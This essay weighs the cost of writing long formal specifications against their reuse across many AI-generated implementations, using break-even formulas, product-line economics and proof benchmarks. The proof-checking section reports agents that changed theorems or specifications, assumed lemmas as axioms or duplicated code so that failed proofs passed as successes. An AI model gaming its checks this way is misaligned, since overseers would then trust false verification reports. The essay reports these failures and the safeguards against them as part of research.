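# Reusing one large specification across many AI-generated implementations

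## How a specification can be as long as the program, and why reuse might justify it

In software engineering, a specification states what a program must do, precisely enough to check the program against it. An implementation is one program meant to satisfy the specification. People have written specifications for as long as they have written programs, but few have written them exactly enough for mathematical proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) describes that practice as a fringe pursuit for decades. AI systems have renewed interest in it because they produce code faster than anyone can read it carefully. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000.

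People could read the specification instead of the program and have a machine confirm that the program meets it. But a complete specification may be as long as the program, in which case reading it saves no work. Reuse might still justify a specification that long, because the work it takes is done only once. The same text can govern a port to another platform, a rewrite in another language, a faster version and the next release, so the work is spread, or amortized, over all of them.

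### Sorting a list

Take a program that sorts a list of numbers. Siek (2024), in *Insertion Sort, Correctly*, specifies it in one English sentence: the function returns a list with the same elements as its input, in sorted order. A proof needs something more exact. Sullivan, in course notes for the proof language Lean, writes it as a condition on a function called sort, which has to hold for every list xs:

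- sort(xs) is in ascending order, and
- sort(xs) is a permutation of xs, meaning the same numbers, each as many times as before, possibly rearranged.

Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter, uses the same pair of conditions.

Insertion sort meets both conditions by taking the numbers one at a time and sliding each into place among those already sorted, roughly as people sort a hand of cards. Given 3, 1, 2, it starts with the 3, puts the 1 in front of it, and puts the 2 between them. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. On a million numbers, insertion sort may need about 500 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. Both are correct because neither condition concerns time.

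Even a specification this small needs an audit, a careful human reading to decide whether a specification or program expresses what its author meant. Livshits's *The Specification Spectrum* gives a sorting test that runs a program on random lists and checks that each number in the result is no larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because the test does not check that the result is a permutation of the input. Running the test more times will not reveal this omission, but an attentive reader might notice it within a minute.

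The machine's part is to check conformance, using a proof or a set of tests to show that an implementation meets the specification. A proof covers all inputs, not just the ones tested. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof. De Moura puts the trusted core of such a checker at a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) compares the arrangement to Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a very short statement and a proof of hundreds of pages. If Lean accepts the proof, a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement faithfully expresses the theorem.

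An easier way to find mistakes is differential testing, which means running two programs on the same inputs and looking for different outputs. For plain numbers, the two conditions above determine the answer, so if insertion sort and merge sort disagree on any list, at least one of them has a bug. But when sorting people by age, two correct programs may disagree, because if Ana and Ben are both 40, either order is acceptable. Behavior that the specification leaves open, on purpose or by accident, is called underspecification. Differential testing can find these disagreements, but somebody still has to decide whether they matter.

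### The size floor

Sorting has a shorter specification, relative to its program, than a lot of ordinary software does. The specification stays at two conditions however elaborate the program becomes, because almost all of a fast sorting program deals with how to reach the answer rather than which answer is right.

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, a March 2026 essay on the blog Haskell for all, Gabriella Gonzalez argues that anyone who makes a specification precise enough to yield a working program reliably will have turned it into code, or into highly structured, formal English that closely resembles code. Gonzalez attributes two mistaken beliefs to promoters of AI coding agents. The one that bears on length is that a specification is simpler than the corresponding code, and the other is that writing specifications is necessarily more thoughtful work than writing code.

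The example is Symphony, an OpenAI system that watches a project-management board and assigns a coding agent to every open task. OpenAI released it primarily as a document, SPEC.md, which users give to a coding agent with instructions to build the system in a language of their choice. Gonzalez quotes its lists of data fields and their types, formulas for how many agents may run at once, a section of pseudocode algorithms, and a summary of settings labeled "intentionally redundant", which is included to help a coding agent. By Gonzalez's measure, the document was one sixth the size of OpenAI's own implementation, which is written in Elixir.

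A retry rule shows why an exact specification can become as long as the code. Suppose a service must wait before retrying a failed task, and wait longer after each further failure. To program this, someone must choose a first delay, a rate of growth and a maximum. Symphony's document specifies all three. The delay is 10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1) milliseconds, up to a configurable cap that is five minutes by default. With that cap, the waits are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, then 300 seconds for every later attempt. The formula is about as long in English as in Elixir, and it is hard to see how a shorter text could specify the same waits. If a program consists mostly of such decisions, its specification will approach it in length. The size floor is the claim that a full specification cannot be much shorter than the behavior it describes, and so may be as long as the code.

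Better code generators do not obviously reduce the detail a specification needs. A system-safety mailing list contributor signing as steve (2026) argued in *N-version programming moves the goal posts* that human and automatic producers of code "would need the same kinds and amounts of detail". Gonzalez cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who doubted that instructing machines in ordinary language would make life simpler for people, and who credited formal symbols with freeing mathematics from attempts to be precise in words.

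Gonzalez also tried this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which produced a Haskell version of Symphony with several bugs. Even after the error messages stopped, the program made no progress on a sample task that asked for a blank git repository. In *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (2026), Alex Kotliarskyi, Victor Zhu and Zach Brock of OpenAI report that Codex, the company's own agent, produced the Elixir version in one attempt and then succeeded in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python. They also say they used the results to find ambiguities in the document. The two accounts are compatible, since Gonzalez made one attempt, with a different agent and in a less common language, while the OpenAI team was revising the specification as it went.

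Symphony is weaker evidence about length than the essay suggests. Its specification is only one sixth as long as the program, and because the Haskell attempt failed, we don't know how long a sufficient specification would be. Gonzalez jokes that further growth would end in Borges's map of an empire, drawn at the size of the empire, but that is a forecast. The excerpts are much better evidence that writing down many small, arbitrary decisions exactly feels like programming, because it more or less is programming. Livshits goes further and claims, without measurements, that a formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, the formal verification researcher Adam Chlipala predicts that specifications will be shortest relative to code where programmers have put the most effort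 into speed, since the tricks that make a program fast don't belong in a description of its results. Sorting and Symphony both fit this prediction.

When a specification can't be much shorter than the program, reading it instead of the code isn't worthwhile for a single program. Someone has to audit a text about as long as the program and then also check that the code conforms to it.

### Many programs, one text

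Hillel Wayne, a writer on formal methods, rejects the slogan in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, a reply to a comic strip with the same message as Gonzalez's title. Wayne argues that a specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, and that code is one member of that set. The specification and the code are therefore different things as long as the set has more than one member.

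Wayne imagines a businessperson who asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometers. A command-line script or a phone app would do. If the businessperson adds that it should be a textbox on a website, fewer programs qualify. The new specification refines the old one, because every program that satisfies the new version also satisfies the old. It still leaves open whether a mile counts as 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometers. But if the businessperson would be content with any of these, the specification is sufficient in Wayne's sense and needs no further refinement.

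Wayne adds in a footnote that the program has to be a reasonable attempt in good faith, which excludes a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. Chlipala drops this condition in *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time*. He imagines a government that hires two bitter competitors, one to write the specification and the other to write any program that meets it. The first has to assume the least charitable reading of every line. This seems the safer standard for code that no person will ever read, but it makes the specification longer, because the specification has to rule out additions like the cryptocurrency miner explicitly.

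Wayne's answer refutes the claim that a specification is nothing but code, but it leaves the minimum size of a specification roughly unchanged. Describing a set of programs can take as many words as describing any one of them. The specification of a tax program, for example, has to include the tax tables, just as the program does. But a specification can be reused for a second implementation only if the set contains more than one program. According to Chlipala, most specifications allow this. They describe what a program should achieve without fixing the method, and they often permit several answers on purpose. The database language SQL, for example, lets a database return rows in any order unless the query demands a particular one.

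Gonzalez may be right that a detailed specification is code, but it could still be worth having. De Moura recommends writing a slow program that is obviously correct, treating it as the specification, and having an AI system write a fast version and prove the two equivalent. For example, insertion sort could serve as the specification for merge sort.

### The argument from reuse

Defenders of reuse can accept that a specification may have to be as long as the program and still argue that it is worth writing, because one specification can serve many programs. Symphony already has six implementations from OpenAI alone. Someone who wanted to be sure of each by reading it would have to audit six programs. With an adequate specification, they would audit one text, and a seventh program would add only a conformance check.

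Others have already made parts of this argument. In *The New Code*, a 2025 conference talk, Sean Grove of OpenAI compared a specification to source code that can be compiled for several kinds of processor. When Microsoft (2025) introduced a toolkit for specification-led development, it suggested asking an agent to write the same component in Rust and in Go to see which runs faster. Tessl quotes Zach Brock describing Symphony as a document "you can materialize into any programming language you want". Chad Fowler observes in *The Phoenix Architecture* that decoding an encoded value must give back the original, whatever data format the encoder and decoder use. De Moura writes that anyone can take a verified open-source library and "replace the implementation while preserving the guarantees".

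Chlipala comes closest to making the whole argument, suggesting that one specification, "or its small evolutions", could pass to "a succession of adversarial implementers". Hickey (2026) puts the economic case most bluntly in *Jas*, a report on a drawing program in five versions, where the cost of the specification "is paid once and amortizes". Several of these writers build or sell such tools, and most of them describe what a specification would permit without measuring what one has saved. Not all of them need reuse to justify a specification's length. Chlipala expects specifications to be much simpler than the programs in many cases, which would make reuse a bonus. Reuse is needed as a justification only if the specification is long.

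In that harder case it depends on four premises:

1. Checking each further implementation takes little human work.
2. People, or their AI systems, do in fact make many implementations under one specification.
3. The specification changes less than the code does.
4. The specification captures what matters, so that swapping one implementation for another is safe.

Premise 1 is most plausible where there are machine-checked proofs. Even then, as Chlipala concedes in a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a person, an AI system or both together must write the proof, though checking it afterward is easy. If a tester instead has to click through the menus of every new version, that work must be repeated each time, even when the specification is reused.

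Premise 2 is about how many programs people actually write from a specification. A specification could allow a million different programs, but reuse won't justify the work of writing it if its owner writes one program and keeps it for twenty years. Cheap code generation is a reason to expect more versions, but a company still needs a use for the second one.

The third premise needs two more terms. A behavior-preserving change alters the code but not the specification, as in a port, an optimization or a refactoring (a reorganization of the code's internals). Specification churn, written u, is the share of the specification's original cost that people must spend again, on average, for each new implementation. If every change preserves behavior, u is zero. If u is close to 1, the owner in effect pays for a new specification every time. The number of implementations needed to break even therefore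 depends heavily on u. *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall*, by Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, counts implementation in multiple languages among the advantages of specifications, but it also calls the specification "the thing being iterated on, rather than the implementation". For teams that work this way, u may be far from zero.

Premise 4 concerns safety more than cost. Suppose a company adopts the sorting test that lacks the permutation condition and has ten programs written to pass it. All ten may lose data and still pass every conformance check. A mistake that appears in every implementation because all have the same source is called a common-mode error. A specification can also omit something that nobody thought of as a requirement. Users come to rely on incidental features that the developers never promised to keep, a pattern programmers call Hyrum's law. A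 newly generated version may drop any of these features and still meet its specification. Chlipala, answering a reader who raised this problem, replied that "undocumented features are bad" and that automation may help to avoid them. This is fair advice for new software, but it does little to help people who already depend on such features in existing software.

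## How many implementations it takes to repay a specification

The simplest way to compare reading the code with relying on a specification is by human effort. Let one full audit of the code cost 1, so that every other cost is a multiple or a fraction of that audit. The comparison needs four more quantities:

- σ (sigma) is the cost of getting the specification right, including writing, reading and correcting it.
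- γ (gamma) is the human cost of one conformance check.
- d is the share of the code that a reviewer must reread for each new version.
- u is the specification churn, so the specification work for each new implementation costs uσ.

Let n be the number of implementations, counting the original. A reviewer who reads code pays 1 for the original and d for each one after it:

reading the code: 1 + (n − 1)d

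With a specification, the owner pays σ and one check at the start, then the cost of the specification changes and another check each time:

using a specification: σ + γ + (n − 1)(uσ + γ)

This assumes that people read the specification but not the code. If they read both, verification only adds to the work, as Hickey (2026) points out in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*.

When σ + γ is 1 or less, the specification costs no more than a code audit even for a single program. Hickey has such cases in mind when contrasting 5,000 lines of Rust or C++ with a 25-line specification. When σ + γ is more than 1, the owner starts with a debt of σ + γ − 1, and each further implementation pays back d − uσ − γ. The specification breaks even once

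n − 1 ≥ (σ + γ − 1) / (d − uσ − γ).

If uσ + γ is at least d, the specification never breaks even, however many implementations reuse it. If uσ + γ is greater than d, each implementation adds to the loss.

### A port, an optimization and a new feature

Suppose that σ is 1.5 and γ is 0.01. Getting the specification right then takes 1.5 times as much effort as auditing the code, and each check takes a hundredth of the effort of an audit. The starting debt is 0.51. These numbers, like the values of d and u below, are illustrative and don't come from measurements of a real project.

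| New version | d | u | Cost if people read the code | Cost with a specification | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 | second implementation |
| Optimization | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | seventh implementation |
| New feature | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | never |

Without a specification, a reviewer has to read all of a port to another language, because all of its text is new. The specification needs only small changes for the port, perhaps for the way the new platform names files. If reading one implementation takes 1 unit of effort, reusing the specification saves 0.96 units on the port, which more than makes up for the extra effort spent on the first implementation. Specifying and checking both implementations takes 1.55 units in total, compared with 2 for reading them.

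An optimization saves much less, because the reviewer would have reread only a tenth of the code anyway. Dividing 0.51 by 0.09 gives 5.67, so the owner needs six optimized versions after the original to repay the specification. The total would then be 1.60 with reading and 1.57 with the specification. Hickey describes a change with no churn, in which the programmer replaces the B-tree that stores a table of keys and values with a radix tree, a different data structure. The specification mentions only the abstract table.

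For each new feature, someone has to decide what the program should now do and add it to the specification. At a churn of 0.08, this work comes to 0.12, already more than rereading the changed code. The owner falls another 0.03 behind with each version and is 0.81 behind after eleven. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) notes that formal verification has historically required significant extra work whenever requirements change.

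The result for features is very sensitive to churn. At these values, the specification can break even only if u is below 0.06. It does so at the thirteenth implementation if u is 0.03 and at the thirty-fifth if u is 0.05. An owner would need to know the churn quite precisely to tell whether the specification will break even after 35 implementations or not at all. The result for optimizations is similarly sensitive to the cost of checking. If γ were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the break-even point would move from the seventh implementation to the twelfth, and at 0.1 the specification would never break even.

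Most programs undergo a mix of these changes, and the savings add up. One port makes up the deficit and leaves a surplus of 0.45, enough to cover the losses on fifteen feature versions. So a specification can be worth having for a program that mostly gains features, as long as someone occasionally ports it too.

### Rereading only the changed code

Someone who has audited one version and receives a slightly different one will read the differences and whatever they affect. Assuming a full audit of every version (d = 1) would make the specification look better than it is. With the optimizations above, it would break even at the second implementation instead of the seventh. In large systems, most of the text stays the same between versions. *Towards Efficient Analysis of Variation in Time and Space* (Thüm, Teixeira and colleagues, 2019) describes successive revisions of such systems as almost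 identical. It counts 61,261 revisions to the main branch of the Linux kernel in a year, with one every five minutes in the busiest weeks, which is too often for anyone to audit the whole kernel each time.

Still, d is larger than the share of lines that changed. The same paper gives a small example of a program that stores objects and can be sealed against access. Its existing methods check for the seal before they read or write anything. A programmer adds a short method that returns all the objects without the check. A reviewer who looks only at the new lines may not notice the missing check, but can find it by comparing them with the older methods, which did not change.

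AI systems complicate the estimate because they can rewrite a whole program as easily as edit it. In Hickey's proposed architecture, the code is disposable and agents regenerate it on demand. I don't think it would be fair to judge the practicality of reading code by assuming that every version is entirely new, with d equal to 1. Regenerating everything makes sense only once people have stopped reading the code, and an owner who meant to keep reading it would ask for small edits. A port from Python to Rust is different because it can't be done through small edits.

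Even for a port, d = 1 may be too high, because people get faster at work they have done before. *Analyzing impact of experience curve on ROI in the software product line* (Tüzün and Tekinerdogan, 2015) reports that the Turkish company Havelsan built three similar command-and-control products separately, with largely the same team, in 75, 63 and 56 person-months. Those figures are for development, but auditors presumably learn too. If auditing a port of a familiar program took half the effort of the original audit, the specification in the example would break even at the third implementation instead of the second.

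### Several programs under one version of the specification

A specification can be reused successively, with each program replacing the last, or in parallel, with several programs remaining in service under the same version, for example on different operating systems. Thüm and colleagues draw the same distinction for software in general, calling it variation in time and variation in space.

Parallel reuse tolerates churn better. Suppose that an owner maintains k programs and adds the same feature to all of them. Someone revises the specification once, at a cost of uσ, and then each program needs a conformance check. Without a specification, a reviewer would have to read the change in k separate bodies of code. The revision therefore saves work if

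kd > uσ + kγ.

With the feature from the table, one program costs 0.10 to reread and 0.13 to handle through the specification. For two programs the costs are 0.20 and 0.14, and for five they are 0.50 and 0.17. The same feature that never repaid the specification in a single line of versions saves work as soon as there are two programs to put it in. In terms of the original formula, each revision now serves k new implementations, so the average churn per implementation falls from 0.08 to 0.08/k. (The later copies may be quicker to read, as with the port, which would reduce the saving.)

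In Hickey's drawing program, a new dialog field or keyboard shortcut is added once to the shared specification and reaches all five versions through the interpreters that read the specification.

The saving depends on how much the programs' requirements overlap. *Economics of Software Product Lines* (Peterson, 2004) gives a formula for this, developed at Convergys, which was moving a family of separately developed products onto common components. If N products have identical requirements, and sharing makes developers neither faster nor slower, the company saves (N − 1)/N of the staff it would otherwise need. For five products, the saving is 80 percent, but it falls to two thirds when Peterson's measure of overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.5, and to half when it is 0.25. These figures count developers rather than reviewers, but the same reasoning applies to specifications. A requirement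 that only one product needs brings no parallel reuse, so the effort spent on it serves a single implementation, as if k were 1.

Keeping parallel products consistent without a shared source can take a lot of work. *The More You Do, the More You Save*, by Gregg, Scharadin and Clements, describes the AEGIS naval weapon system, which had developed as separate copies for different ships. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, found that 35 percent of the effort on requirements went into keeping the copies in step. After the company moved to a single configurable set of requirements and code, that work disappeared, and each added product saved more than the one before. Gregg, Scharadin and Clements work for Lockheed Martin and for the vendor of the configuration tool, so they are not neutral, but the 35 percent figure describes the old arrangement and doesn't depend on how well the tool works.

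### Break-even figures for reusable code

Software engineers were doing nearly the same calculation for reusable code decades ago. Frakes and Terry, in *Software Reuse*, a 1996 survey, describe a model that Gaffney and Durek published in 1989. Writing a component for one use costs 1, making it reusable costs E, and fitting it into each product costs b. Over n uses the total is E + nb, against n for writing it afresh each time, so the component breaks even at

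n = E / (1 − b).

The formula for specifications reduces to the older model's when d = 1 and u = 0 (a port with no churn), with σ in place of E and γ in place of b.

In most published estimates, reusable code repays the investment within a few uses. IBM estimated that reusable code cost 1.5 times as much to write and that reusing it cost 20 percent of writing new code. Break-even is then 1.9 uses, so the second use repays the investment. On a large air traffic control project for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reusable software often cost twice as much as ordinary software, which moves break-even to the third use if reuse still costs 20 percent of writing new code. Managers at Toshiba also thought that a component had to be used at least three times. In a study by Favaro, simple components broke even after two uses, graph structures after about five, and the most complex component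 after thirteen.

The cost of each use also matters a great deal. Gaffney and Durek put b at 0.85 when a team reuses only the source code and has to redo the requirements, design and testing, and at 0.08 when the team redoes only the testing. With E at 1.5, the component breaks even at the tenth use when b is 0.85 and at the second when b is 0.08. Reusing a specification whose conformance checks take a lot of human work is similar to reusing only the source code.

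Research on product lines, families of products that a company builds from shared parts, has found similar numbers. Tüzün and Tekinerdogan put the usual break-even point in that literature at two or three products. In a widely used set of sample values, shared parts cost 150 percent of ordinary development to build and 10 percent to reuse. A calculation at Havelsan put the break-even point at the second product when it assumed constant development costs, and at the third when it allowed for the team getting faster at building separate products.

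Choosing a realistic alternative has a similar effect. Krüger and Berger (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Costs of Clone- and Platform-Oriented Software Reuse*, combined 26 interviews at Axis, a maker of network cameras, with data from 57 publications. In the median study, building features for a shared platform cost about 20 percent more than building them for one product, and developing a new variant from the platform cost 67 percent less. But companies rarely build a similar product from scratch. They usually copy and adapt the old one, which by one report saves 35 percent. If E is 1.2 and b is 0.33, the platform becomes cheaper than building from scratch at the second product, but cheaper than copying only at the third. This estimate is rough because the percentages come from different studies, but copying is an alternative to a platform in roughly the same way that rereading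 the changes is an alternative to a specification.

Krüger and Berger also found that passing bug fixes between variants cost more with a platform than with copies, contrary to what researchers usually assume. One interviewee said of passing fixes between long-lived copies, "we don't do it at all". A shared specification creates the same obligation as a platform does, because when it changes, its owners have to update and check every program that is supposed to conform to it.

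Frakes and Terry warn that nobody had derived the cost-benefit models from data or validated them against it. The figures are also for reusable code, which saves writing, whereas a specification is supposed to save reading. And Gaffney and Durek's model has no term for revising the component between uses. The usual figure of two or three uses therefore gives some support to the result about ports, but almost none to using a specification through a long series of new features.

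### Which of these costs AI lowers

AI's clearest effect is to raise n, the number of implementations. Hickey estimates that all five versions of the drawing program took 120 to 160 evening hours in total. But more implementations help only if each one saves something. If a program only gains features at the rates in the table, the owner loses 0.03 on each implementation, and faster development makes that loss more frequent.

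AI may also lower γ, at least where the conformance check is a proof. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) expects language models to make formal verification vastly cheaper. *AI with Authority* reports 2,087 commits in 37 days, during which no incorrect proof entered the record and no proof needed human review. People concentrated on the statements and the design, where the errors were. But the measured effort of checking varies widely, and manual testing took the largest share of the remaining developer time on Hickey's drawing program.

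Machine time is a separate expense, which γ doesn't include. Hickey found that, for five software components in Rust, having an AI agent specify and verify its own code always cost more than having it only write the code. The increase stayed below 40 percent for three of them and reached 2.9 times the original cost for the most expensive. A company might still accept that expense to save an engineer an afternoon of work.

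The evidence suggests that AI can speed up drafting. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that takes about 28 minutes per program to write and verify a formal specification, and contrasts this with five months of manual work on a parser for security certificates. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is an average over test programs and the second comes from one real project. Zietsman (2026) cites a study at BMW in which AI wrote test scenarios from feature descriptions in under five minutes. Practitioners reported that this often saved a full developer-day per feature. Zietsman adds that people's effort shifted from writing the scenarios to reviewing them.

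Reducing drafting effort could matter more than it first appears, because σ counts at the start and again in every revision. Suppose that writing accounts for 0.5 of the 1.5 and AI eliminates that part. σ then falls to 1, and optimizations repay the specification at the second implementation. Feature work also breaks even at that point and then saves 0.01 per version, though slightly higher churn would erase that saving.

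The remaining work is careful human reading, and AI does not obviously reduce it. *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some evidence that AI can help. It describes the development of a simulation, in which having AI review the specification before generating any code took about a sixth of the time of the other approach tried. But AI reviewers may not know what the author meant. Zietsman gave four AI reviewers small functions with planted errors and no specification. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, and three of the four reviewers missed it every time. Another broke a rule about which medical code may come first in a diagnosis, and none noticed in twenty attempts. The samples are tiny, and Zietsman chose the errors to be obscure. Still, a model that doesn't know a rule is unlikely to notice when a specification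 leaves it out, so someone who does know the rule has to read the text.

The unit of effort is a code audit, so AI help with reading matters only if it helps more with code or more with specifications. If it halves the effort of reading both, the reading part of the comparison doesn't change. If it halves the effort of auditing code and does nothing for specifications, σ doubles to 3 and γ to 0.02. The port would then break even at the fourth implementation and the optimizations at the twenty-seventh. Specifications might instead become easier to read than code. Hickey has designed an experiment to test whether a different logical notation would help people read specifications, but has not yet run it on any readers.

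### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares only costs, and its most important omission is that a proof gives more assurance than a reading. An auditor of a large program gets tired and may miss a violation of the specification that a proof would have ruled out. An owner who would otherwise want two independent audits of everything should double the cost of reading. Feature work then costs 2 at the start and 0.20 per version if people read the code, against 1.51 and 0.13 with a specification, so the specification is cheaper from the first program on. This advantage is much smaller if the conformance check is a set of tests. A person reading code may also notice a problem that the specification never mentions, which a conformance check can't do.

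The formula also doesn't account for timing. The owner pays most of σ before the first program is finished, while the savings may be years away or may never come if the company cancels the port.

It also assumes that somebody would otherwise have audited the code. *Intent Formalization* (2026) observes that developers often accept AI-generated code with little or no review. Developers who do this spend almost no effort reading code, so a specification won't save them effort, however many implementations reuse it. They would need a different reason to write one, such as the failures it might prevent.

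## What it costs to check each new implementation

The earlier examples assumed that a conformance check takes a hundredth of the effort of a code audit (γ = 0.01). The real figure depends mostly on whether the check is a proof, a set of tests or a person reading the code.

### Checking by proof and by testing

Suppose an AI system has written a merge sort, and the owner wants to know whether it meets the two sorting conditions. A check by proof has three steps:

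1. Someone states a theorem about this particular program, namely that its result meets both conditions for every list.
2. An AI system searches for a proof. It might first prove that merging two sorted lists gives a sorted list, and then use that fact at every level of the recursion.
3. The trusted core of the proof checker, called the kernel, accepts or rejects the finished proof.

Arnaud Spiwack, a programming-language researcher, had agents prove a small program correct. In *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026), he reports that they would guess an entire proof, which was nearly always wrong, and then alter it until it passed. Bad guesses waste machine time, but a sound kernel won't accept a proof of a false theorem.

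To test an implementation, someone chooses inputs, runs the program and compares the results with what the specification requires. The next implementation can reuse the same tests, seemingly with even less work than a proof would take, but tests can miss bugs. For example, a merge sort that loses a number only in lists longer than 65,536 elements will pass any set of tests with shorter lists. Adding tests may not help much. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a report on machine-checked translation, cites data on about 100 large Java systems, in which the share of code that the tests ran had no significant relationship to the number of bugs reported after release.

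Someone who wants assurance about the untested inputs therefore still has to read the code. A proof removes that need, at least for the properties stated in the theorem.

### What people still have to trust

CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program should. Its developers wrote the proof in Rocq, a proof language formerly called Coq. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents directed by one expert moved the compiler and its proof to Lean. Users of the new version have to trust Lean's kernel and its three standard axioms. They also have to trust the definitions of what C and assembly programs do, the C parser, the assembler, the linker, the Lean compiler, and some unverified code that passes data between the old and new parts. Most of these stay the same from one version of the compiler to the next,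 so examining them is mostly one-time work, like σ, and adds little to γ.

An agent writes new text for each check, and it can finish its task by changing the theorem instead of proving it. Spiwack's agents altered specifications and assumed lemmas as axioms. One duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a refactoring was correct. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that the Kimi K2.5 model sometimes added a hypothesis to the theorem or rewrote the specification, which turned failed attempts into reported successes. The researchers then had a program compare the protected text with the original and undo any changes. This protection takes no human effort per check, provided that the specification is kept separate from the code and proofs. Spiwack also recommends isolating the important statements, because people overlook a changed statement among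 thousands of lines of revised proof.

A theorem also can't rule out problems it doesn't cover. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) supervised an agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software and had 49,280 proof obligations checked by machine, yet the proofs missed several critical defects. Spiwack kept reading the generated code because even a full specification of a function's results leaves out how the function computes them, and the agents wrote slow code or changed the algorithm when that made a proof easier. Speed tests might replace some of that reading, but an owner who cares about the method would have to specify it or read the code.

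### How often AI systems complete the proofs

CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming problems in Lean, each with a description in English and a reference specification written by a person. Sosso and colleagues gave the problems to three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent had a single attempt at each problem to write a function and prove that it conformed to the reference specification. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 105 problems, Claude on 104 and Kimi on 77.

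Those scores understate the agents' ability because 80 of the reference specifications were flawed. The CLEVER team agreed after reviewing the findings. On the 78 problems that had no flaws, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 72, Claude on 70 and Kimi on 53. When CLEVER first appeared, the best result on this stage was 14 of 161, with older models and a ten-minute limit.

Claude's proof attempts took a median of about seven minutes and cost a median of $1.17, although those that reached the one-hour limit cost about $11. A successful proof didn't show that the specification was right, because Claude also proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications.

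In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues supplied the specification and the program and asked only for a proof, which is closer to a pure conformance check. Numina-Lean-Agent, a system built around Claude Code, proved all 32 of the sound CLEVER problems and 159 of 183 from Verina, a second benchmark. Kimina-Prover, a model trained specially for proofs, proved 7 and 34, respectively. Kimina-Prover had one attempt and did not see the checker's error messages, whereas the agents could read them and try again.

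Letting the model keep trying also made a large difference in an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), which tested models on 423 Lean specifications, including the Verina problems. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 percent of them in five tries without reasoning or a way to look up existing lemmas. With reasoning, lookup and a running record of its own attempts, it solved 60.3 percent within ten calls to the model and 95.0 percent within fifty. The ten-call runs cost about 15 cents per problem. On the hardest group, 62 problems about arithmetic with very large numbers, the extra forty calls raised the score from 19.4 to 87.1 percent. They did not make up for a weaker model, since GPT-5.4-mini solved only 57.0 percent of all the problems within fifty calls.

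Yao suspected that agents sometimes stick with an unpromising early strategy for too long, and designed a tree search to prevent this. A parent agent assigns different strategies to several subagents, reads their reports and picks a partial proof for the next group to continue from. This solved 67.8 percent with fifty calls, far fewer than the single agent did. A later design let the search continue from a subagent's whole conversation, and solved a wider range of problems of intermediate difficulty with fewer tokens. The single agent still did better on the hardest problems.

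CLEVER's problems are mostly single functions, and larger projects have needed more human help. According to Lean (2026), the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker stops programs from misusing references to data. The work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, but new proof strategies required human insight, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

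### Repairing and porting an existing proof

A new implementation often has a predecessor with a proof, so an agent can adapt that proof instead of starting from nothing. Adapting proofs used to take a lot of work, because even a small change to the code can break them, as engineers at Amazon found. This was the task where the agents impressed Spiwack most. After a change to the code, they repaired the affected proofs and added missing lemmas in other files. When they concluded that something couldn't be proved, they gave counterexamples that helped to find the mistake.

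The project, a small program for deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, took longer than Spiwack would have needed to write it by hand without proofs. Generating the proofs cost roughly 100 times as much as generating the code. But much of the delay came from the specification. Its main invariant, a condition that must stay true while the program runs, was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack got it wrong at first. An owner who reused that specification for a second program wouldn't have to repeat this work.

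*Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Microsoft Research, including porting and refactoring existing proofs for new frameworks. Three experts finished all the case studies in two weeks, and Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that the proofs would have taken about half a year by hand. If that means half a year for one person, the experts needed roughly a quarter of the labor. They described problems in ordinary language, reviewed specifications that the agents had generated, and occasionally supplied a key invariant. When people have already reviewed the specification, supplying invariants is probably the main part of this work that each new implementation would still require. Swamy also ported a verified garbage collector between two versions of the proof language F*, which Spiwack judges was still labor-intensive, though much less so than a manual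 port.

CompCert is the largest of these ports. The part that Wang and colleagues moved has 149,038 lines in Rocq, and the agents completed all 4,908 recorded proof obligations in about six weeks. The expert sent 1,071 messages, of which 951 were about organizing the work and only three gave technical direction. Toward the end, with 471 obligations still unproved, the expert decided which files the agents should work on and when to start afresh, but didn't suggest any proofs.

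This port was harder than one between two programming languages because the agents also had to translate the specification. The first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that had become "True". Lean had accepted them because "True" is a valid statement and easy to prove. AI reviewers compared the translation with the original over eleven rounds, and this stage used about 59 percent of all recorded tokens. No proof connects the Lean definitions to the Rocq ones, so the evidence that they match consists of those reviews and differential testing. With optimization on, the old and new compilers produced identical intermediate code for all 18,807 programs compared.

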